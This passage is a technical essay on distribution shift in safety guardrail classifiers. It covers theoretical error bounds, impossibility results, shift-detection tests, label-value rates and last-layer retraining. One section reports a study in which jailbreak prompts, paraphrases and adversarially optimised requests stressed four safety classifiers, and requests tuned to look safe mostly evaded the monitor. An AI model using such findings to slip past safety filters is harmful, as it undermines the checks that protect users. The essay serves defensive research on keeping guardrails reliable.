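Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took another route, which doesn't need density ratios or assume covariate shift. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce. For every $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The error after the shift is at most the error before it, plus half a distance between the two distributions, plus the combined error $\lambda$ of the single classifier that does best on both. The precise definitions are

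$$d(P,Q) = 2 \max_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_P[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in H}\left[\varepsilon_P(h) + \varepsilon_Q(h)\right].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$. On $Q$, the classifier $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most $\varepsilon_Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $Q$. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)$ higher than their rate of disagreement on $P$. On $P$, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_P(h) + \varepsilon_P(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

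The developer knows $\varepsilon_P(h)$ from an ordinary labelled test set.

The distance is large when two classifiers that agree on the old requests can disagree on the new ones. In the legal-prose example it could be as much as $2 \times (0.5 - 0.001)$, so with a source error of 1% and $\lambda = 0$ the bound is about 51%. The distance measures how much the error could rise on the new wording, but the error may not rise at all. A classifier that understands legal prose as well as plain English might still have a true error of 1%.

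The attraction of this distance is that one can estimate it without labels, again by training a model to tell old requests from new ones. The better it separates them, the larger the distance. But an estimate from $m$ unlabelled requests on each side adds a term to the bound, which Ben-David and colleagues give as

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence, and $D$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of points that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on a representation of 768 numbers has $D = 769$. With 100,000 requests from each side and 95% confidence, the term is about 1.7. No error rate exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing the term down to 0.05 would take about 195 million requests from each side. The theorem shows what the error depends on, but the bound is too loose to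 certify a guardrail.

The problem with accuracy from the first section also applies here. If one new request in a thousand is harmful, a classifier with a proven error below 1% on $Q$ could still have a recall of zero. One could apply the theorem to harmful requests only, but picking those out of the new traffic requires the missing labels.

### The term that nobody can see

Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from $Q$, because its definition includes $\varepsilon_Q$, the error on the new requests. Ben-David and colleagues say that $\lambda$ embodies adaptability, since if no classifier does well on both distributions, we can't expect to find a good one for $Q$ by training on $P$.

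The size of $\lambda$ depends on which features of the text the classifier uses. In the previous section's example of 1,000 requests, 60 harmful ones changed from plain to formal wording. A classifier that uses only tone has the lowest combined error over the two periods if it blocks nothing. Its error is then 9.1% in each period, so $\lambda$ is 18.2%. For a classifier that uses the whole text, $\lambda$ can be close to zero. But it may still be large if the label describes the sender's purpose and harmful senders have adopted wording that harmless senders also use.

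A tighter bound does not remove the need for target labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) compares the 2010 bound with a later one by Mansour and colleagues, which replaces the source error with the rate at which $h$ disagrees with the best source classifier. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ have the same distribution of inputs and that $h$ is the best classifier for both, with an error of 3% on each. The 2010 bound gives 9%, and the later one gives 3%, the true error. But the later bound also includes the best target classifier's error on the target, which takes labels to estimate.

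Some developers instead try to shrink the distance by training the representation until a model can't tell old requests from new ones. Johansson and colleagues object that the theorems behind this assume a fixed representation and leave out the information lost in training. If old and new requests have the same distribution of representations, any classifier that uses those representations blocks the same share $b$ of both. Its error on each is at least the difference between $b$ and the share that is harmful. If 0.1% of old requests and 5% of new ones are harmful, the two errors must add up to at least 4.9 percentage points, whatever $b$ is. Blocked people who try again raise the harmful share among new requests, so matching the distributions forces the classifier to misclassify some requests.

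Johansson and colleagues also argue that making the densities equal is often unnecessary, and propose a bound that depends on how well the old inputs cover the new ones. Coverage is closer to what a guardrail developer needs to know, which is whether the old data contain anything like the new wording.

### What no method can do without labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a cleverer method cannot avoid the distance and $\lambda$. Earlier work had shown that a small distance between the inputs and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, even for a developer who simply trains on the old data. The new theorems show that covariate shift with only one of the two is not enough. Under either pair of assumptions, for any method that sees labelled data from $P$ and unlabelled data from $Q$, there is a case in which its error is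 at least one half, with probability at least one half.

The proof builds two cases that the developer can't tell apart, because the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data are the same in both. Requests are points on a line, with old requests at the odd positions and new ones at the even positions. The old requests are all harmless, and the new ones are either all harmful or all harmless. Because the odd and even points alternate, any stretch of the line holds about equal shares of both, so the distance between the two samples is tiny. Covariate shift holds in either case, since no position occurs in both samples and so no label has changed. A rule that blocks 70% of the new points has an error of 30% if they are all harmful and 70% if they are all harmless. The two errors add up to 100% for every possible rule.

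A guardrail can be in the same position. Suppose requests in legal prose, absent from the old data, suddenly become common. People may have reworded plain requests that the classifier blocked, or a law school may have started using the chatbot. A method that treats each text as a point without meaning can't use the log to tell these cases apart, however long the log gets. If the new requests are all harmful or all harmless, one correct label is enough to tell which.

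The same paper gives two examples, one in which importance weighting removes every error and one in which it makes every decision wrong. In both, each request has a position from 0 to 1, and a classifier blocks everything below a cut-off and allows the rest. The old requests are spread evenly, and they are harmful below 0.7, harmless between 0.7 and 0.9, and harmful above 0.9. The best cut-off on the old data is 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth. The new requests all fall in that top tenth. If they are harmful, as the old ones there were, the unweighted classifier misses every one. Weighting makes the old requests outside the top tenth irrelevant, so the weighted classifier moves its cut-off to 1 and makes no errors. If the new requests are harmless, the unweighted classifier correctly allows them all, while the weighted one blocks them all.

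As I've stated it, the harmless version violates covariate shift, because requests in the top tenth used to be harmful. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues fix this by using the alternating positions again, so that no exact position has both an old and a new request. They also note that adding overlap changes little, since one can give every missing point a very small probability under $P$. As with the one-in-a-million legal prose earlier, overlap then holds but the sample contains nothing to reweight.

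The theorems concern the worst case and assume that the developer knows nothing about the new wording beyond the two samples. Real guardrails start from language models trained on a great deal of legal prose, and may well recognise a request for a restricted chemical written in that style. The theorems allow for this but rule out a guarantee, and they imply that more unlabelled traffic can't confirm that the classifier recognises such requests.

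*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under stronger assumptions: covariate shift, a close relationship between source and target, and a small known set of classifiers that includes one with no errors on the target. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ possible 20-word sequences. The paper also identifies settings in which adaptation works using mostly unlabelled examples from the target and an ordinary number of labelled examples from the source. Unlabelled requests are therefore worth collecting if something is known in advance about how the old and new texts are related.

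*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over possible tasks, each consisting of a source, a target and a true classifier. This distribution can express what a developer believes beforehand. Suppose a developer believes from experience that 90% of sudden new wordings come from blocked people and 10% from new harmless users. If the two cases look identical, the best guess is to block, which is wrong with a probability of 10% however many unlabelled requests the developer collects.

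### Testing whether a shift does harm

A more modest goal is to find out whether the shift matters to the classifier in use. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, define a harmful shift as one that may weaken a model's ability to generalise. ("Harmful" here refers to the shift and not to the requests.) Their test looks for questions that the old data leave open:

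1. Train a new classifier on the old labelled data to agree with the deployed one there, and to disagree with it as often as possible on the new requests. All the disagreements together count for less than a single old example, so agreement on the old data comes first.
2. Train further classifiers on the new requests where none has yet disagreed, and record the share on which at least one does.
3. Repeat the procedure with unseen requests from $P$ in place of the new ones, and compare the two shares.

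If the old data determine the answers on the new requests, the new classifiers can't disagree much more on those than they do on unseen old requests. In the earlier example of rude and polite requests, a classifier that relies on tone and one that relies on content agree on all the old data but disagree on polite harmful requests, so the test should raise an alarm, though it can't establish which classifier is right.

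Ginsberg and colleagues report detecting shift better than existing methods on images and tabular data, with as few as ten new examples. Those experiments did not include text. In earlier work on images, a simpler method that compares the distribution of a classifier's outputs before and after the shift needed about 200 examples. Ginsberg and colleagues also point out that such a test can miss some shifts if the representation loses information.

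Without labels, one cannot detect a pure change in $P(y \mid x)$, because it does not change the inputs. A change in the inputs can be detected, but it does not prove covariate shift, in which $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The inputs also change under label shift and when harmful senders switch to ordinary wording.

### A trial on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried monitoring and reweighting on four misuse classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion.

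Each simulated stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets: paraphrases of harmful requests, requests in Singlish, long texts containing harmful passages, known jailbreak prompts from public collections, and requests with automatically optimised endings. The simulations used 20 random seeds and two window sizes, with 800 streams in total.

The monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. It raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold that Leong set using 50 streams without a shift.

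In 694 of the 800 streams (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift stayed quiet. The other 106 had a false alarm, either before the shift or in the matching stream. No shift went undetected. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 requests. DeBERTa's monitor took 28 requests to detect paraphrases and ShieldGemma's took 86, so one setting will not suit every classifier.

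These results measure whether a monitor detects a change in scores, which is different from a loss of accuracy. The shifted requests were mostly harmful and the reference requests were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would give the shifted requests high scores and set off the alarm. Harmful requests with low scores matter most to a developer, but they have scores like those of harmless traffic. Leong tested 22 requests that had been altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe, and DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

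The streams also switched completely from old to new requests, which real traffic rarely does. In a simulation with a constant mixture, the monitor needed about 20% shifted requests to detect the change 80% of the time. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took more than 900 requests. Harmful requests may well make up far less than 4% of real traffic.

DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong drew harmless requests from five sources, including code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong tested only DeBERTa in this way.

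The study's test of reweighting used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels in place of one. A developer calibrates it on labelled examples so that the set contains the true label a chosen share of the time, here 90%, and the system abstains unless the set has exactly one label. The share of sets that contain the true label is the coverage. After an alarm, Leong estimated density ratios with a model that separates old requests from new ones, and reweighted the calibration examples. The results for paraphrases were:

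| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | Coverage after | Coverage after reweighting | Effective sample size, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers. Their representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with a few hundred examples a linear model can separate almost any two groups in that many dimensions. The model gave every old request a probability near zero of being new, so every estimated ratio fell to 0.1, the lowest value Leong allowed. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the effective sample size is at its maximum of 300. This high value is a bad sign, whereas the low value in the legal-prose example resulted from correct weights.

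Part of a model's accuracy in separating old requests from new ones has nothing to do with the shift. When Leong randomly split harmless requests for Text-Moderation into "old" and "new", the model separated the examples it had trained on with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on others.

Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios stopped the weights from collapsing. On the public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose by 33 points for Llama Guard, to 88.5%, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5%. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did. Leong did not repeat the test on the other kinds of shift. The 32 dimensions keep 82% to 91% of the variation in the representations, but the discarded part may contain what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a loss of information that Johansson and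 colleagues warn about.

The gains in coverage are weak evidence that reweighting restores accuracy. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the examples after the shift counted as harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, which violates the covariate-shift assumption behind the weights. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained. A system that always answers "harmful or harmless" has 100% coverage without deciding anything, so some of the regained coverage may come from requests that a person would still have to read.

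## What theory says a few labelled examples are worth

Suppose reviewers label some of the new requests, so the developer has $N$ old labelled requests from $P$ and $n$ new ones from $Q$, with $N$ far larger than $n$. Several theorems give the number of new labels that the old ones are worth. This number is usually of the form $N^a$, where $a$ depends on how the two distributions differ. If $a = 1/2$, a million old labels are worth a thousand new ones.

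These minimax results give the smallest excess error that any method can guarantee over a whole family of possible pairs $P$ and $Q$. Excess error is a classifier's error on $Q$ minus the error of the best classifier available.

### When old requests thin out around the new wording

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, assume that every old label is still correct. What matters then is how many old requests lie close to the new ones. Take a new request $x$ and the neighbourhood $B_r$ of all texts within distance $r$ of it, measured for example between representations, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. Their exponent $\gamma$ is the smallest number for which some constant $C>0$ satisfies

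$$P(B_r) \ge C\, r^{\gamma}\, Q(B_r)$$

for every radius and practically every new request. With $\gamma = 2$, halving the radius can cut the ratio of old to new requests in the neighbourhood to a quarter.

If the density ratio has an upper limit, $\gamma$ is 0. This holds for the legal prose of the previous section, which was 500 times as common in the new traffic as in the old. But exponents leave out constants, such as the 500 here. 200,000 old labels included only 200 in legal prose, as many as 400 new labels would.

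At the other extreme, $\gamma$ is infinite if some new requests have no old ones near them. This happens when a classifier trained on English receives its first Portuguese requests, unless its representation places a sentence close to its translation. $\gamma$ is also infinite if the new requests vary in a way that the old ones never did. Rewordings that follow a template fall in between. If the old requests vary in 22 independent ways and the new ones in only 10 of those, $\gamma$ is the difference, 12.

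For target inputs that are spread fairly evenly, the best guaranteed excess error is of the order

$$\left(N^{\frac{2s+d}{2s+d+\gamma}} + n\right)^{-\frac{s(1+m)}{2s+d}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of ways in which the new requests vary. The smoothness $s$, at most 1, is larger when similar texts have similar probabilities of being harmful. The margin $m$ is larger when few requests have a probability of being harmful close to one half. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the labelled examples closest to a request, achieves this rate.

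The first term in the brackets is the number of new labels that the old labels are worth. With $d = 10$ and $s = 1$, a million old labels are worth a million new ones at $\gamma = 0$, about 32,000 at $\gamma = 4$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 12$. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the number falls towards one.

No method can improve on this rate, even given $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ exactly, so more unlabelled traffic does not help. It can still show which requests to label. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a procedure by Berlind and Urner that labels a request only if fewer than $k$ of its $2k$ nearest neighbours already have labels. The procedure can be run without knowing $\gamma$, and with high probability it needs no new labels when the old data are plentiful enough. For a guardrail, this means sending reviewers the requests that are least like anything in the training set.

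Real texts would never fit a template exactly. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, allow for this in the related problem of estimating a number instead of a label. The old data are worth as much as they would be if the new inputs lay exactly on the lower-dimensional set, as long as the new inputs stay within a certain distance of it. That distance shrinks as the amount of data grows.

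### When old labels point the right way but faintly

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study a form of concept shift. Old and new requests cover the same inputs with similar density, but the probability that a given input is harmful changes from $\eta_P(x)$ to $\eta_Q(x)$. They assume that the two probabilities lie on the same side of 1/2, so the more likely label stays the same. Their relative signal exponent, written $\theta$ here, then measures how clearly the old labels favour it:

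$$\left|\eta_P(x) - \tfrac12\right| \ge C \left|\eta_Q(x) - \tfrac12\right|^{\theta}.$$

Suppose that $C = 1$ and that reviewers now call a certain wording harmful 60% of the time. If $\theta = 1$, earlier reviewers must have called it harmful at least 60% of the time. If $\theta = 2$, they may have done so as little as 51% of the time. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 100 times as many labels as telling 60% from 50%, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

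This could happen if hurried crowd workers labelled the old requests and policy experts label the new ones. Crowdsourcing is one of Cai and Wei's examples. If the old labels are cleaner, $\theta$ can be below 1, in which case each old label is worth more than a new one. If the old labels were random for a wording on which the new ones are clear, no finite $\theta$ works.

The best guaranteed excess error has the same form as before, with a different exponent on $N$:

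$$\left(N^{\frac{2s+d}{2\theta s+d}} + n\right)^{-\frac{s(1+m)}{2s+d}}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $s = 1$, a million old labels are worth about 139,000 new ones at $\theta = 2$. Much of the difficulty in ten dimensions is finding any similar requests, and old labels still help with that even when their signal is weak.

Cai and Wei's assumption that the old and new probabilities of harm are on the same side of 1/2 is a serious one for misuse classifiers. In the earlier example, the probability of harm in the formal register rose from 1% to 38%. Both figures are below one half, so the assumption holds, and the old labels correctly show that most formal requests are harmless. But an operator who blocks at 5% should allow formal requests at 1% and block them at 38%. Counting each harmful request 19 times turns the 5% threshold into an even split and changes the two probabilities to 16% and 92%. These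 are on opposite sides of one half, so the theorem no longer applies.

### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, work with a fixed set $H$ of classifiers that training could produce and let both the inputs and the labels change. Let $\mathcal{E}_P(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_Q(h)$ be the excess errors of classifier $h$ on the old and new requests, relative to the best classifier in $H$ for each. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\rho$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

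$$C \cdot \mathcal{E}_P(h) \ge \mathcal{E}_Q(h)^{\rho} \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } H.$$

So $\rho$ limits how badly a classifier that is nearly perfect on the old requests can do on the new ones.

The noise-free case shows what this means for the number of labels. Leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of $H$. Training on $N$ old labels brings the source error down to about $1/N$, and by the definition of $\rho$ the target error is then at most about $N^{-1/\rho}$. Training on $n$ new labels alone gives a target error of about $1/n$. The new labels therefore beat the old ones once

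$$n > N^{1/\rho}.$$

| Transfer exponent $\rho$ | Possible target error when the source error is 1% | New labels needed to match a million old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 22% | 100 |

With noisy labels, the best guaranteed excess error is, up to logarithms,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_P)\rho}},\ \left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_Q}}\right\},$$

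where $D$ is the VC dimension of $H$, and $\beta_P$ and $\beta_Q$ run from 0 for the noisiest labels to 1 for clean ones. (The proof that no method does better covers every case short of perfectly clean labels.) Noise in the old labels alone can cost as much as a higher exponent. With $\rho = 1$, clean new labels and the noisiest old ones, a million old labels are worth 1,000.

An exponent of 2 arises when the old data contain few borderline requests. Suppose that each request has a position on a line, that harmful requests lie on one side of zero, and that the classifier has to find this cut-off. The new requests are spread evenly around zero, while the density of old requests is proportional to their distance from zero. Placing the cut-off 0.1 too far out then produces a target error of about 0.1 but a source error of only about $0.1^2 = 0.01$, because few old requests lie between zero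 and the misplaced cut-off. Rewording plausibly causes this kind of shift, since people who reword a blocked request are looking for the cut-off.

The exponent is infinite when the best classifier for the old requests makes avoidable mistakes on the new ones. In the earlier example of rude and polite requests, a rule that blocks on tone alone has a source error of zero but allows every polite harmful request, so no finite $\rho$ satisfies the inequality. If one old request in 1,000 is harmful but polite, the tone rule has a source error of at least 0.1%, and the inequality can hold with a constant of up to 1,000. The exponent is then finite, but only 1,000 of every million old labels distinguish tone from content.

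Unlike $\gamma$, the transfer exponent can be small even when old and new inputs do not overlap. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of linear classifiers through the origin, with old inputs on one sphere and new inputs on a larger one. Such a classifier uses only the direction of an input, so $\rho = 1$. If rewording a request moved its representation only in ways that every classifier in $H$ ignores, the old labels would keep their full value.

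The distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can make it far too pessimistic by comparison. In another of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the new ones from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5. Here $\rho = 1$, and the error falls as fast with old labels as with new ones, apart from a factor of 2. But the distance between the distributions is fixed at 1/4, so the bound never gets close to zero, however many old labels are used.

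Old data can even be more useful than new data if they are concentrated near the cut-off. In that case $\rho$ is below 1, and at $\rho = 1/2$ a thousand old labels are worth a million new ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this "super-transfer." A developer who writes pairs of barely permitted and barely forbidden requests is trying to create data of this kind.

### Using both samples without knowing the exponent

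The formula is a minimum of two terms, so up to a constant the best guarantee comes from using one sample and ignoring the other. The developer doesn't know which one to use, because $\rho$ is unknown. They could train one classifier on each sample and compare the two on new held-out labels, but 100 labels can't separate an error of 1% from one of 3%, and Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that choosing this way can lose most of the benefit of a large $N$.

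Their method keeps every classifier whose error on the new labels is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest achievable, then picks the one among these with the lowest error on the old labels. It attains the smaller of the two terms, up to logarithms, without knowing $\rho$. It still works when $\rho$ is infinite, because it uses the old labels only to choose among the classifiers kept in the first step.

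They also consider the reverse order, which keeps the classifiers that do well on the old labels and then picks the one that does best on the new labels. This is closer to how developers update a guardrail, starting from a trained model and adjusting it with a few examples, and the old data are no longer needed after the first step. But the guarantee requires that the best classifier for the old requests is also a best one for the new requests. After a policy change, the first step would discard the classifier that is best for the new requests.

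Which labels to buy also depends on $\rho$. In the noise-free case with $\rho = 2$, reaching an excess error of 1% takes about $100D$ new labels or $10{,}000D$ old ones. Buying more old examples is therefore worthwhile only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a new one, which may well be the case if a language model writes them.

### When pooling harms

The simplest way to use both samples is to pool them, giving every label the same weight. Suppose that 100,000 old labels put the rate of harm in a certain wording at 1%, that the true rate is now 38%, and that reviewers have labelled 30 new requests in this wording. The pooled estimate is

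$$\frac{1{,}000 + 0.38 \times 30}{100{,}030} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The new labels alone give about 38%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.62/30}$, or about 9 percentage points.

That estimate is rough but good enough for the decision. If the operator blocks at 5%, the 30 labels lead to the wrong choice only when at most one of the labelled requests is harmful, and the chance of that is about 1 in 90,000. The pooled estimate would not reach 5% until reviewers had labelled about 12,100 new requests.

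A trained classifier makes the same mistake less visibly if its representation does not distinguish the old requests in this wording from the new ones. Both then get the same score, and the old labels determine it because there are far more of them.

### How much weight the old labels should get

Ben-David and colleagues have a spam filter in mind, trained on many users' email, and a new user who has marked a few messages by hand. They train a classifier to minimise a weighted combination of its error on the new labels and its error on the old ones:

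$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_Q(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_P(h).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ ignores the old data, and $\alpha = n/(n+N)$ is plain pooling. With 30 new labels and 100,000 old ones, pooling gives the new labels a weight of 0.0003.

Their bound on the excess error of the resulting classifier is, with constants and logarithms simplified,

$$2\sqrt{D\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{N}\right)} + 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

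The first term is the error from having too few labels, and the second is the error from using labels from a different distribution. The mismatch between the distributions, $A$, equals half the distance from the previous section plus $\lambda$, the lowest combined error of any one classifier on both. Adding old data shrinks the first term but not the second. Once $n$ exceeds $D/A^2$, the best choice is $\alpha = 1$, however large $N$ is. With $D = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, values close to those in their experiments, this threshold is about 3,130 new labels.

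Those experiments used Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as the source. A linear classifier used the 1,600 most common words and word pairs to classify reviews as positive or negative. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than using only old data, only new data or plain pooling, and the value that minimised an approximate form of the bound also gave a low test error. The method needed little information about the target labels, because words used to praise a book are usually also used to praise a shirt. Ben-David and colleagues could therefore treat $\lambda$ as negligible. For a guardrail after a change in policy, $\lambda$ may be the largest part of $A$.

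The example with one wording shows more directly how the weight should depend on the conflict between old and new labels. Let $p$ be the true rate of harm now, and let $b$ be the difference between the old rate and $p$. The old sample is so large that its own sampling error is negligible. If the estimate gives weight $w$ to the new labels and $1-w$ to the old rate, its expected squared error is

$$w^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-w)^2\,b^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + p(1-p)/b^2}.$$

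The old labels, however many there are, should count as $p(1-p)/b^2$ new ones, where $p$ is the new rate and $b$ is the change in the rate. When the rate has gone from 1% to 38%, that is 1.7 labels, so the 30 new labels get 95% of the weight and the combined estimate is about 36%. If the rate had only gone from 1% to 2%, the old labels would count as 196 new ones and get 87% of the weight.

In practice the developer doesn't know $b$ and has to estimate it from the same 30 labels. If one of them is harmful, the new estimate is 3.3%. That's compatible with the old rate of 1%, at which the chance of at least one harmful request among 30 is 26%. If 11 are harmful, the old rate is almost certainly wrong for the new data.

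Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, turn this reasoning into a general method for estimating a function. They compute a confidence interval from the new data, then use the estimate from the old data if it falls inside the interval and the nearer end of the interval if it doesn't. With 30 new labels at 38%, an interval of two standard errors either side runs from 20% to 56%. The old estimate of 1% lies below it, so the method returns 20%, which is cautious but still far above a threshold of 5%.

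They prove that old data improve the estimate only while the conflict is smaller than $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, ignoring constants, where $n$ is the number of new labels. In one dimension with $s = 1$, this limit is 0.1 at 1,000 new labels and 0.01 at a million. For any fixed conflict, the old data therefore stop helping once there are enough new labels.

But Cai and Pu measure the conflict after allowing for a simple difference (a polynomial) between the old function and the new one. If the probability of harm had risen by the same amount for every formal request, that would not count as conflict, because a few new labels are enough to estimate the increase. Old data become useless when the difference is too irregular to learn from the new labels.

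Some methods can favour the old labels when they conflict with the new ones. Cai and Wei's adaptive classifier, which needs no knowledge of $\theta$, collects a request's nearest neighbours from both samples. When the two groups favour different labels, it follows the group with the stronger evidence, which depends on the number of neighbours and how far their average label is from 1/2. With 100,000 old labels and 30 new ones, it would follow the old ones. This is sensible if the more likely label never changes, as they assume, because any disagreement is then due to chance, but it fails when a policy revision changes that label.

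### Refitting only the last layer

The number of labels needed also depends on how much of the classifier they have to determine. In the noise-free case, the excess error is of the order $D/n$. An entire language model has a huge $D$, but its last layer, a linear classifier on a representation of 768 numbers, has $D = 769$, so reaching an excess error of 5% would take about 15,000 labels. If only ten of the 768 numbers mattered and training could find them, $D$ would be 11 and about 220 labels would be enough, plus some for the search.

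Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on classifiers that had learned a shortcut. One of their datasets shows land birds and water birds, mostly in front of a matching background, so a model can do well by recognising water. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the data as usual.
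2. Throw away the last layer and keep the representation.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small labelled set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. A penalty drives most of the weights to zero, because the set is small compared with the number of features.

Accuracy on the worst group of bird images rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

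They also tested a model on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. Each group combines a label with whether the comment mentions, for instance, a religion or a gender. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. This matched the best method that retrained the whole model, but 70.1% is still poor. The refit also made more mistakes on ordinary comments, which an operator with mostly ordinary traffic would notice first.

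Balancing the data matters as much as refitting only a small layer. In the earlier example, after the switch there were 61 harmful and 99 harmless formal requests, and 30 harmful and 810 harmless plainly worded ones. Kirichenko and colleagues' recipe would keep all 30 from the smallest group and draw 30 from each of the others. A developer who added only the harmful formal requests would teach the last layer to block the formal register. Because the balanced set is half harmful, unlike real traffic, the developer also has to reset the threshold after refitting. The network should not have trained on any of the 30 requests per group, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on held-out data works significantly better than reusing the training data.

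Building a set balanced across groups requires knowing which group each request belongs to, so someone must already have noticed the new form of a reworded request. Kirichenko and colleagues describe follow-up work by Qiu and others that avoids the need for such a set by weighting each held-out example according to the model's loss on it.

### When the representation merges harmful and harmless texts

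A refitted last layer can use only the information in the representation. If the representation records only the register, a new last layer must either block all 160 formal requests, including the 99 harmless ones, or allow them all, including the 61 harmful ones. More labels give a more precise estimate of the harmful share, which is 38% here, but do not help the classifier separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

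In general, no last layer on a representation $z$ can have an error on $Q$ below

$$\sum_z Q(z)\,\min\{Q(y=1 \mid z),\ Q(y=0 \mid z)\}.$$

Only a change to the representation lowers this floor, and that means training more of the network, with a larger $D$ and more labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested when a network's representation loses information about the feature that determines the label. They made images with a simple feature in the top half, the digit 0 or 1, and a more difficult one in the bottom half, which determined the label. The bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck, depending on the version. When the top half predicted the label perfectly during training, the networks relied on it entirely and misclassified every image in which the two halves were mismatched. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half with high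 accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images were mismatched, it could do so in all three versions.

If guardrails behave in the same way, a few polite harmful requests in the original training set are worth more than one would expect from so few examples, because they lead the network to represent content as well as tone. Guardrails may also have an advantage over these image networks, which were not pretrained, because the underlying language model has already learned to represent content from a lot of other text.

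Evidence from less artificial data is mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. It could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

A developer can test for merging by fitting the last layer on 100, 200 and 400 new labels and measuring each fit's error on other new labels. If the error keeps falling, more labels will help. If it levels off well above the rate at which reviewers disagree, the representation is probably what limits accuracy.

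### Why the formulas do not give a number for a real guardrail

None of the exponents is known for any text classifier. Each describes what happens as neighbourhoods or errors shrink towards zero, so no finite sample of requests can determine it. The adaptive methods attain nearly the best rate without being given the exponent, but a developer can't use them to work out in advance how many labels to buy. If $\rho$ could be anywhere between 1 and 3, the number of new labels needed to match a million old ones could be anywhere from 100 to a million.

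The rates are also worst cases. In the nearest-neighbour formula with $d = 768$, $s = 1$ and $m = 0$, a million new labels reduce the excess error by only about 2%, a factor of $10^{-6/770}$. Real classifiers learn from far fewer labels because the probability of harm does not vary independently in 768 directions. The lower bound shows that some task in the family is this hard, but not whether recognising a reworded request is such a task.

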